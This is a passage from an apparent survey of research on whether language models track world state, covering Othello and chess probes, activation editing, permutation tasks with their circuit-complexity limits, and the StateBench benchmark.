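Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that the probes decode. They changed the hidden state at the latest move until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour. They repeated the edit at each layer from a middle layer upwards, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and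 from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

With the new labels the edit is much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state at each layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w$$

Here $w$ is the direction for the wanted state of the square and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. After changing a disc's colour this way, the model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. After removing a disc, it averaged 0.02. These results are much clearer than the mixed results from grammar, and they show that the model's predictions depend on the board state the probe reads.

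The editing experiments change the hidden state at the latest move and measure the next prediction. They do not test whether the change carries over to the board at later moves, so they do not show that the model tracks the board incrementally. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT's understanding as dynamic because the model adjusts its board as the game goes on. The board read out from the hidden states does change with the game, but it would also change if the model recomputed it from the full list of moves each time.

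Some evidence suggests that the model recomputes the board from the moves so far instead of updating it after each move. A game can last 60 moves and the model has eight layers, so it cannot apply 60 updates, one per layer. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy information from earlier moves to later tokens, including which squares players have used. After that single step, a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy, although the model had not computed a chain of intermediate boards.

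Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped. Removing this "flipped" direction for one disc changes the predicted moves largely as expected (0.486 errors, against 1.686 without the edit). In principle, a model could combine the previous board with these flips to get the new one, so the flips look like part of an update rule. Nanda and colleagues consider this an unexpected hint about how the model computes the board, since a transformer does not run recursively over the moves.

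An appendix to the 2022 paper shows that nonlinear probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares whose state had lasted for some moves, but not too many. They were less accurate on squares that had just changed. Those squares matter most for state tracking, but an average over the whole board largely hides the lower accuracy on them.

### One board or many local rules

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often become readable at an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the correct board. This suggests that the model doesn't always work out the board and then choose a legal move from it. They suggest that it needs less of the board late in the game, when more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Board edits still worked in this part of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model seems to have more than one way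 of reaching its prediction.

The probes' success in early layers also suggests that much of the board is easy to estimate. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 90.8% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" after the first of eight layers, and successful linear probes even on a one-layer model. A single layer can't compute a long chain of flips step by step, but it could combine many partial rules, such as one that predicts a square's owner from who played there and whether its neighbours are occupied. The 2024 analysis "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" is the best-known case for this view, and later work on chess cites it as evidence that the model's internal board is fragmented.

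Local rules and an internal board are compatible, since the rules could produce the values that the probe decodes and later layers use. But a model that works this way should fail in positions where its rules do not apply, and an average over ordinary games will include few such positions.

### Chess

Chess has more kinds of pieces and much more complicated rules, but also a huge supply of human games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained transformers with eight and sixteen layers on 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation, with one character per token. The models were not given the board or the rules, but 99.6% and 99.8% of their moves, respectively, were legal. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

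Karvonen trained separate linear probes for white's and black's moves, with 13 possible labels for each square. The best probe on the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for the same architecture with random weights. For the smaller model, the figures were 99.1% and 75.0%.

Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the hidden state, leaving the text of the game unchanged. The model should then choose a move that is legal without that piece. On the altered board, 92.0% of the larger model's moves were legal with the edit and 40.5% without it. The edit also made some other pieces less distinct in the probe's readout.

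Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the eight-layer model. Without any edit, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board. Editing only the first layer cut this to 7.7%. The share rose with each later layer to a peak of 85.5% at the fifth, then fell to 42.5% at the eighth.

Edits at the middle layers have a strong effect, while edits at the last layer have almost none. By then the model has probably computed its move, even if a probe can still read the board.

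### Playing to make the model fail

A chess model whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time in ordinary games may still not have learned the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines a model as sound if it gives a valid continuation after *every* valid sequence. One counterexample shows that a model is unsound, so Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that look for one.

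Researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on six datasets of human, computer and random chess games. Several opponents then played white against each model, starting from 1,000 openings taken from its training data. The strongest opponent chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another chose the move that most increased the error of a linear probe trained to decode the board from the model's hidden states. If the model relies on the board state that the probe decodes, corrupting that state should cause illegal moves.

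The table gives the percentage of games in which the model made an invalid prediction. Both models had learned only to predict the next token.

| How white chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games | The same human-game model after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97.2 | 38–39 | 86.4 |
| To mislead the board probe | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
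| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |

None of the 24 models was sound, although the best made legal moves more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary test games. The model trained on human games looks robust at first but fails far more often once a game leaves familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that its moves steer games back towards such positions.

Some of these failures are milder than an illegal move, because the count includes predicting that the game is over when it is not. Of the 97.2% in the first column, 44.5 points come from illegal moves and the other 52.7 from false endings. The random training games never stopped early, so a false ending is a real mistake about the state of the game, but a model could make it while tracking most pieces correctly.

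Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board their probes read has little causal role. An opponent that tried to mislead the probe was less successful at forcing illegal moves than one that played random moves. Training the model and the probe together raised the probe's accuracy on pieces from 88% to 100% for the random-game model, but the strongest opponent still succeeded in 97.6% of games. When the probe-misleading opponent forced an illegal move from either of the models in the table, the board that the probe read was usually accurate enough to rule that move out.

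These results seem to contradict Karvonen's, possibly because the probes read different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits had almost no effect. The network could have used the board in its middle layers and left a copy that a probe can still read in the last layer. Their evidence therefore counts only against a causal role for the board in the last layer. Their broader claim that the extracted boards have no causal role in most models needs a test at the middle layers. The finding about soundness does not depend on the probes.

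Another benchmark, *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), uses no probes. It trains networks to output the full game state after every move, including castling rights and move counters, and counts a state as correct only if all 75 of its labels are. The largest networks, with roughly 40 million parameters, got 99.95–99.99% of states right in human games and 96.60–99.03% in random games of the same lengths. In the original random games, which were longer, the best score was about 80%.

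Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state forward instead of looking back at earlier moves. The recurrent networks did much better at 3 and 8 million parameters, but on human games the difference nearly disappeared at larger sizes. Testing only on human games would have missed most of the remaining errors. The models were trained to predict the true board, so the scores show what these architectures can learn from direct supervision, not what a model learns from predicting moves.

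### When the probe might run the program itself

A probe for a program's state may succeed even if the hidden state contains little more than a list of the commands so far, because the probe itself may learn to execute them. Jin and Rinard (2024) developed a control for this in *Latent Causal Probing*, using a setup from their earlier work.

The programs steer a robot around an 8×8 grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each training text gives the starting grid, the final grid and then a program of six to ten commands that leads from one to the other. A 350-million-parameter transformer learned to predict the next token in these texts. The intermediate grids never appear in the texts, but they are useful for predicting the next command. If the robot is one square short of its goal, the last command is probably "move". The probe is trained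 to predict these intermediate grids from the hidden states.

The control uses the same trained model and hidden states but labels the probe's data as if the commands had different meanings. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". The robot ends up one square to the east under the real rules, but one square to the north if the two commands swap meanings. The researcher trains a second probe to predict the robot's states under the altered rules. If the hidden states contain only the commands and the probe executes them, a probe should be able to learn either set of rules. If the language model has already computed part of the real state, the first probe should have an advantage.

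Jin and Rinard write the comparison as

$$\mathrm{acc}(M, M) - \mathrm{acc}(M, M')$$

where the first entry gives the rules behind the language model's training data and the second gives the rules behind the probe's labels. $M$ stands for the real rules and $M'$ for the altered ones. The altered rules must not be harder to learn, since otherwise the second probe could do worse for that reason alone. The formal conditions are

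$$\mathrm{acc}(M', M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M, M) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{acc}(M, M') \ge \mathrm{acc}(M', M)$$

When these assumptions hold, a positive difference means that the language model's own learning contributed to the probe's accuracy. Checking the assumptions directly would require training a second language model on the altered rules, but the comparison requires only a second probe.

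The altered states are a better control for state tracking than the random tags that Hewitt and Liang gave to words. A probe can only memorise random tags, whereas the altered states follow from the same commands as systematically as the original states do. Jin and Rinard report that the language model represents the intermediate states and that its representations generalise to new sequences of commands.

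A positive difference shows that the language model did some of the computation, but the probe may have done the rest. The model also has the final grid in its context before it reads the program, so a probe for a late state could partly work backwards from that grid. The method also requires exact rules that the researcher can swap, and these are hard to define for a story about a key.

### Belief-state geometry

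In the games and programs above, the sequence determines the state exactly. Many other sequences leave the state uncertain, and a reader can only assign probabilities to the possible states. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. It resembles the information state from dynamic semantics, but gives the probability of each situation instead of only whether it is possible.

A hidden Markov process is a simple source of such sequences. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and then may change state. For example, a process might have three states, A, B and C, and two tokens, x and y. The probability of emitting x is 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C. After each token, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. The reader knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens.

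Suppose all three states are equally likely at first and the first token is x. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by its chance of producing x and rescales the results to add up to one. A final step then accounts for a possible change of state.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the token | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of emitting x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
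| After rescaling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the possible change of state | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The 0.52 for A comes from $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.1$. This last row becomes the starting belief for the next token, so the calculation no longer needs the earlier tokens. A second x gives 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13.

To probe a transformer trained on such sequences, the researcher computes the belief $b_t$ at every context position and fits a linear regression from the hidden state $h_t$:

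$$\hat b_t = W h_t + c, \qquad \text{minimising } \sum_t \lVert b_t - \hat b_t \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ has three rows, one for each hidden state of the process. The target is three probabilities rather than the single correct label used for the probes above. Because the probabilities add up to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Belief-state geometry is the pattern formed by the points for different sequences. The regression tests whether a linear map can reproduce this pattern from the transformer's hidden states on sequences it was not fitted to.

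Recent tokens alone can partly predict the probability of A. That probability is 0.62 after "x, x" and 0.45 after "y, x", so a regression on only the last token will be wrong, but not by a large amount. A convincing probe result has to beat both regressions on the last few tokens and a probe on a network with random weights.

It also helps to choose a process, like ours, in which the next-token probabilities do not determine the whole belief. Someone certain of B expects x with probability 0.3. So does someone who gives A a probability of 0.4 and C a probability of 0.6, since $0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. If x comes next, the first person expects another x with probability 0.31 and the second with probability 0.45. A model could therefore give the correct next-token probabilities from a hidden state that does not distinguish the two beliefs, but a regression onto the full belief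 would show that the distinction is missing.

### Training a model to keep a compact state

A recurrent network has to keep this distinction in the state it carries forward. A transformer can leave it out of the current hidden state and attend to the earlier tokens when it needs it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an objective that trains hidden states to contain everything relevant to the future.

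They define a belief state more generally, as any vector that predicts all future tokens as well as the full history does. During training, a small extra network receives the final-layer hidden state $h_t$ and the next token $x_{t+1}$, and has to predict the next hidden state:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

The network $f$ predicts the next hidden state without access to earlier tokens, so $h_t$ has to contain whatever $f$ needs. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both this prediction and ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, $h_t$ must be a belief state, because one could use $h_t$ to predict the next token, use $f$ to get the next hidden state, and repeat this until the end of the sequence. Next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that $h_t$ is a belief state. After training, the transformer runs as usual without $f$.

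The researchers tested the method on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The model receives turns as input, and the state is the current intersection. All the models always chose a legal turn on familiar kinds of route, so the researchers used harder tests. One checked whether the model continued identically after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. Another forced random detours.

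| Training objective | Same continuation from the same place | Valid routes despite detours | Effective dimensions of the hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 65% | 85% | 160.1 |
| Next eight tokens | 64% | 95% | 57.7 |
| Next hidden state | 71% | 95% | 52.7 |
| Perfect map | 100% | 100% | – |

The new objective produced the most compact hidden states, but predicting several tokens at once achieved nearly the same compactness and the same resistance to detours. The new objective had a clearer advantage in giving the same continuation from the same place, though it still fell well short of a perfect map.

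The probing evidence comes from a different dataset of simple children's stories. Teoh and colleagues froze each model and trained 20 linear probes on its hidden states, one for each of the next 20 tokens. Probes on the new model matched those on an ordinary transformer for the next token and were the best at predicting distant tokens. This suggests that the new model's hidden states contain more information about how a story will continue.

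These probes predict words, however, and a hidden state can help predict later words by encoding topic or style. Teoh and colleagues did not study the structure of the learned representations, so it is unknown whether a key's location would be easier to read from them. On a permutation task, the extra network $f$, a recurrent network trained alongside the transformer, could carry a state forward well beyond the length of the training sequences, but the transformer did not generalise in the same way.

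## Permutation tasks and the limits of fixed depth

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. In a permutation task, the model reads a sequence of permutations and has to give the order of the objects after the last one. Few objects stay put for long, and the text never includes their final positions, so most of the shortcuts that worked for beakers and boxes fail. A random guess is right one time in six with three objects and one time in 120 with five. Complexity theorists know a lot about how hard the task is, so researchers can work out what a transformer can and cannot do before probing one.

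### Four steps on three objects

Suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold a coin, a key and a letter, and Ana rearranges them four times.

| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coin | key | letter |
| 1. Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2 | key | coin | letter |
| 2. Move everything one box to the right, and the last object to box 1 | letter | key | coin |
| 3. Swap the contents of boxes 2 and 3 | letter | coin | key |
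| 4. Swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2 | coin | letter | key |

This method computes each row from the row above it, so it needs one round of work for each step.

It is also possible to combine the steps before looking at any of the objects. Whatever the boxes hold, steps 1 and 2 together swap boxes 1 and 3. Steps 3 and 4 together move everything one box to the right. Neither fact depends on the other, so two people could work them out at the same time. A second round combines the two results into a single rearrangement, which swaps boxes 2 and 3. Applied to the starting order, it gives coin, letter, key, as before. With earlier steps written on the left,

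$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

This works because composing permutations is associative, so the grouping does not affect the result. Each round halves the number of permutations left to combine, so 100 steps take seven rounds and 1,000 steps take ten.

Halfway through, the two methods have different things in memory. Two rounds of the first method produce a world state, "letter, key, coin". One round of the second produces "everything moves one box to the right", which isn't enough to tell where the key is. A probe for the key's location would fail on this intermediate result, even in a model that is about to get the right answer.

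### Why a fixed number of layers runs out

A transformer has the same number of layers whether it reads ten steps or ten thousand. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses two classes of problems from circuit complexity to explain how this limits what a transformer can compute. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

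$TC^0$ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates can take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. $NC^1$ allows only gates with two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length (*The Lagrangian Brain*, 2026). Every problem in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$.

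A transformer with a fixed number of layers falls within $TC^0$, at least if its numbers have only about $\log n$ bits for an input of length $n$. Each layer consists mainly of sums and products, which threshold circuits can compute at constant depth, and a fixed stack of such layers still has constant depth. Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is complete for $NC^1$, meaning that every problem in $NC^1$ can be translated into a sequence of these permutations. So unless $TC^0 = NC^1$, such a transformer cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of them, since that would put all of $NC^1$ in $TC^0$.

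Nearly everyone in the field expects that they differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), from June, still lists superpolynomial lower bounds against general $TC^0$ circuits as a central open problem. AI systems have since settled many old questions in complexity theory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results released that October, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none of their headings mentions a separation of these two classes. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

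With three objects the problem is easier, because counting is enough. Let $s$ be "swap boxes 1 and 2" and $r$ be "move everything one box to the right". Step 3 in the example has the same effect as $s, r, r$, so the whole sequence is $s, r, s, r, r, s$. A swap reverses the direction of the rotations after it, so a rotation counts as $+1$ if an even number of swaps came before it and $-1$ if an odd number did. The first $r$ counts as $-1$ and the other two as $+1$ each, for a total of $+1$. There are three swaps, an odd number, so the sequence reduces to one rotation followed by one swap, which again gives coin, letter, key. A constant-depth circuit can do this counting for a sequence of any length. Similar methods work for four objects, but not for five or more.

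Text that encodes the hard version can look ordinary. In one example from Merrill and colleagues, five people each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then start trading. Another of their examples is chess in a notation that gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard notation, which Karvonen's chess models use, also names the type of piece and may be easier to follow.

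A simple recurrent network can compose permutations with a single layer because it carries a state forward and updates it one step at a time. Merrill and colleagues prove that this does not extend to all recurrent networks. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also carry a state forward, but their updates are so restricted that they fall within $TC^0$, like transformers. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the simple recurrent network learned to compose permutations of five objects, but transformers and state-space models with a fixed number of layers did not.

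### More layers or more text

The limit on fixed depth concerns sequences of unlimited length. Depth has to grow only slowly with length, because steps can be combined in pairs. If each round of pairing takes a few layers, doubling the sequence adds only those few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to recognise any regular language, which covers every problem that requires tracking a finite number of possible states. Their construction repeats the same block of layers and works at all lengths, whereas earlier constructions needed different weights for every input length.

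By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for sequences of 107 tokens and 80 layers for 440,000. The 48 extra layers allow the length to double twelve times, or once for every four layers. These figures show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Still, the short stories in probing experiments are far below these limits, so a lack of depth does not explain why a model loses track of a key after three moves.

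Making the model wider is far less efficient, since the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Writing out intermediate results works much better. Suppose the model reads the four steps and then writes "key, coin, letter", "letter, key, coin" and so on before it answers. The text carries the state forward, as the hidden state does in a recurrent network, so the model only has to look up the previous line and apply one step to produce the next. This is a shallow computation. Each new token also gets a full pass through all the layers, so a thousand written states provide a thousand sequential passes.

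But the written record has to be long enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a record whose length grows only with $\log n$ adds nothing beyond $TC^0$. For an input of 1,000 steps, a record of ten binary symbols has only 1,024 possible versions, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and accept if any one is valid. With one written arrangement of five objects per step, there would be $120^{1000}$ possible records, far too many to check this way. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise show that the number of written steps must grow faster than $\log n$.

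Written reasoning makes probing results harder to interpret. If the model has just written "letter, key, coin", a probe that recovers the key's location from the next hidden state may only be detecting what the model wrote. To test whether hidden states track the world without written reasoning, the researcher has to probe before the model writes any of these locations down.

### Four algorithms and what they predict

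In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues worked out which methods a transformer could use on permutations, derived what a probe should find at each layer under each method, and tested these predictions on trained models. Let $a_t$ be the permutation at step $t$, $s_t$ the arrangement after that step, and $T$ the length of the sequence.

In the sequential algorithm, layer $l$ applies the next permutation to the arrangement from the previous step, so after $l$ layers the model has the right arrangement for about the first $l$ steps. At later tokens, the hidden state still contains only the permutation at that step. A probe for the current arrangement should be correct on a fraction $l/T$ of the tokens.

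The associative algorithm is the method of pairs. After one layer, the hidden state at each token holds the combined effect of the last two steps. After two layers it holds the effect of the last four, and after $l$ layers that of the last $2^l$:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

Once this window reaches back to the first step, the combined effect is the current arrangement. A probe should be able to read the arrangement at a fraction $2^l/T$ of tokens, up to 100%. For a sequence of 100 steps, the two predictions differ greatly.

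| After layer | Sequential, $l/T$ | Associative, $2^l/T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 6 | 6% | 64% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |

The parallel algorithm, which is the counting method for three objects, finishes after a constant number of layers at every token, so probe accuracy should jump to 100% at some early layer and stay there. For five objects, no such algorithm exists if $TC^0 \neq NC^1$.

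In the parity-associative algorithm, which was new, the model first computes the parity of the permutation, meaning whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce. A transformer can do this for a long sequence in a few layers by counting the odd permutations in it. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model then works out the rest of the answer by combining steps in pairs. A probe for parity should reach 100% accuracy in early layers, while a probe for the full arrangement should improve exponentially with depth, as in the associative algorithm.

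Li and colleagues also predicted how each algorithm would respond to activation patching. The patch copies hidden states between two sequences that differ only in the first permutation, and it covers all tokens up to some point. If it switches the output, the patched tokens still carried the information about the first permutation that the model was going to use. In the sequential algorithm, this information moves one token to the right with every layer, so the patch has to cover one more token. In the associative algorithm, the number of tokens it has to cover roughly doubles with every layer. The parity-associative algorithm should also produce a middle region in which a patch restores everything about the answer except its parity.

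### What the trained models did

The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tune it for 20 passes through the data. The model has to output the arrangement after every step, with the loss

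$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=0}^{99} \log p(s_t \mid a_0 \ldots a_t)$$

With 12 layers, the sequential algorithm could complete only about the first 12 of the 100 steps. The associative algorithm needs seven layers to complete all 100, if each round takes one layer.

All the models analysed in detail matched either the associative or the parity-associative predictions, for both three and five objects. Probe accuracy for the current arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth, and the length of the patch needed to change the answer grew in the same way. Each model fell into the same group under probing and patching. The models showed no sign of the sequential algorithm, and they did not use the parallel algorithm for three objects, although it would have been possible.

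The groups differ most clearly in where a linear probe can read the parity of the current arrangement. In parity-associative models, parity was readable from early layers. Around the second layer, probes on some three-object models gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if only parity were available, since three of the six arrangements share each parity. In associative models, parity was readable only at the last layer or not at all. A hidden state can therefore contain the complete answer even when a linear probe cannot read a simple property of it.

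Attention patterns support the same division. Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend more to odd permutations than to even ones, and scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it does so. The highest scores in the parity-associative models were 90.1% for three objects and 83.6% for five. In the associative models, no head scored above 6%. Attention in these models formed a rough tree in which later layers connect more distant tokens, though it had many extra branches.

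The two groups also differ in how well they handle new lengths. Both stay almost perfect up to roughly the training length, then fail abruptly. In parity-associative models, the parity of the answer remains correct for longer than the answer itself. In associative models, the answer and its parity fail at the same length, which is usually greater. In one experiment with gradually longer training sequences, associative models trained on only 25 steps could already handle 50, while parity-associative models could not. The researchers suspect that the second stage of the parity-associative algorithm relies on something brittle, such as memorised combinations.

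These models produce the right arrangement after every step, before anyone asks about a particular object, but they don't track it incrementally in the usual sense. The idealised associative algorithm computes the arrangement after step 100 by combining the arrangement after step 36 with the joint effect of the next 64 steps, without using the arrangement after step 99.

### What decides which algorithm a model learns

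Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with and without pretraining on text, and with up to 12 orderings of the data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. In some setups, changing only the order of the training examples changed which algorithm the model learned.

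Which algorithm a model will learn is apparent early in training. Models that learn the parity-associative algorithm first learn to predict parity over the full 100 steps, and only then learn the arrangements. In the other group, parity and arrangement predictions improve together. The researchers could therefore classify models after 10,000 training steps in the later experiments.

It also suggested a way to steer them. Models trained first to predict only parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have favoured the associative algorithm. To steer models towards the associative algorithm, the researchers first trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents whose tokens were permutations drawn from a few "topics" with different frequencies. Models that started from random weights then always learned the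 associative algorithm. Training on completely random documents had no such effect. The paper gives no tested explanation for why topics matter.

### What the signatures leave open

Li and colleagues describe their predictions as "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions. A model that runs the associative algorithm must show exponential growth in probe accuracy, but so would a model using any other method in which each layer roughly doubles the length of text it can handle. Their evidence against the sequential algorithm is therefore much stronger than their evidence for any particular alternative.

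The probes also did not directly test the associative algorithm's most distinctive prediction, which is that every token stores the joint effect of the last $2^l$ steps. They were trained on the current arrangement and its parity, and for a long sequence the joint effect differs from both. Probing for the effect of steps 37 to 100, for example, would be a more specific test. The patching results are consistent with such partial products, but they show only where information flows, not what form it takes.

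The results also need qualifying because the models were trained for exactly this task, with the correct state as the target after every step. It is therefore unsurprising to find that state in the last layer, and how it develops across the earlier layers is more informative. Ordinary text does not require a language model to work out the whole world state at every token. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in natural language, and pretrained models without such training show a different pattern across layers.

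### Four levels of state tracking

Tracking permutations of five objects is the hardest kind of finite-state tracking, and most real problems may be easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) divides state-tracking problems into four levels by the kind of change they allow. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level (algebraic name) | Line of code | Example in a story | What is enough to solve it |
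|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | The vase breaks. | Checking whether something has happened |
| Overwrite (aperiodic) | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Ana puts the key in the drawer. | Finding the latest change |
| Self-referential (soluble) | `x = x + 5` | Ana flips the light switch. | Counting, with wrap-around |
| General | `x = y` | Alice and Carl trade coins. | Composing rearrangements |

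The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any finite state-tracking problem can be built as a chain of simple parts, each of which may depend on the states of the parts before it. A problem's level depends on which kinds of parts it needs. Although the text describes swaps, three-object permutations count as self-referential because counting solves them. Five-object permutations belong to the general level.

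In an idealised transformer, one attention head can solve the overwrite level by finding all the assignments to a variable and copying the value from the latest. The paper's construction for counting with wrap-around uses eight layers. If $TC^0 \neq NC^1$, this kind of transformer can solve the first three levels at unlimited length, but not the fourth. The result depends on idealised attention and on numbers whose precision grows with the length of the input. With ordinary softmax attention and fixed precision, only the write-once level is guaranteed to be solvable, though this too depends on how the arithmetic is modelled. By contrast, some versions of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent architecture, can express all four levels.

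### StateBench

The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark with 8 to 64,000 assignments to 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables. The researchers first generate a problem at the general level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new values. They then replace the swaps to get matching problems at the lower levels, with the same number of variables and changes in the same positions. Every problem comes in six formats: program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, status lights, "magic numbers" hidden in a long text, and people in rooms, with sentences such as "Taylor moves to Bob's current location."

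The first experiment trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on up to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite levels at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, transformers without position information failed immediately, while those with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token order, kept working up to about ten times the training length. Transformers did not fully learn the general level even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly on the first three levels, up to 250 times the training length. It also learned the general level at the training lengths, but did not generalise perfectly to longer sequences.

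The transformers' failure at the general level seems surprising because much smaller Pythia models learned five-object permutations over 100 steps. One likely reason is that the Pythia models received the correct arrangement after every step, while the StateBench models had to learn from the final state alone. The StateBench sequences were also longer and could have more variables.

Open pretrained models did worse than the models trained for the task. The pretrained models were two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and the other a hybrid with recurrent layers, and some smaller models. Each model chose among five possible final states, and the paper reports each model's best result across the six formats.

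| | Write-once | Overwrite | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on the task | Learned, limited generalisation | Learned, limited generalisation | Not fully learned |
| Open 7B models | Good | About 90%, falling with length | Chance at every length |
| Frontier models | Strong | Strong | Chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems about magic numbers but close to chance when the same problems were phrased in terms of spreadsheet cells. Results from probing a model on a single type of story are therefore likely to depend partly on the phrasing.

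The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, all released in September 2026. They had to write out the final state instead of choosing one. They failed in the same way at the self-referential level as at the general level. The paper describes them as reasoning models, and written reasoning can in principle get around the limit of fixed depth, so the theory doesn't explain these failures by itself. Accurately tracking thousands of changes is difficult even when every step is easy, because one mistake can make all the later states wrong.

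The paper measures this fragility as sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could alter the final result. The median is 0.08 for write-once and overwrite problems and about 0.75 for the two higher levels. At the general level, models trained on the task were less accurate on problems with higher sensitivity. The Python functions in CruxEval, a test of code understanding, included many with very low sensitivity and many with very high, so real programs seem to need the higher levels fairly often.

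### Where everyday updates fall

Most changes in probing stories are overwrites. "Ana puts the key in the drawer" sets the key's location to a new value, whatever it was before. The tidying stories by Drożdż and Heilbron work the same way. Permanent changes, such as a vase breaking or somebody eating an apple, are write-once. Switches and running totals are self-referential. However, the hierarchy covers only finitely many states, so it excludes totals without an upper limit.

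Sentences that refer to another entity's current state are harder to classify. If Ana carries the key into the kitchen and drops it there, the key's new location depends on hers, but her location never depends on the key's. This is still at the overwrite level because it is a chain of two overwrite problems. The general level requires dependence in both directions, as when people trade coins. "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" also belongs there if a text has enough boxes, because a series of such moves can use an empty box to swap the contents of any two others. This was the operation on which GPT-3.5's accuracy fell so quickly in Kim and Schuster's tests. In their reanalysis of the Alchemy probe, almost all the changes that the probe got right involved draining a beaker, which is an overwrite because it sets the beaker's contents to "empty".

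It is not known how often ordinary prose requires the two higher levels. Stories that contain only overwrites are a weak test of incremental tracking, because a model can locate the key by looking up the last sentence that moved it.

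## Reading attributes and relations of several entities at one position

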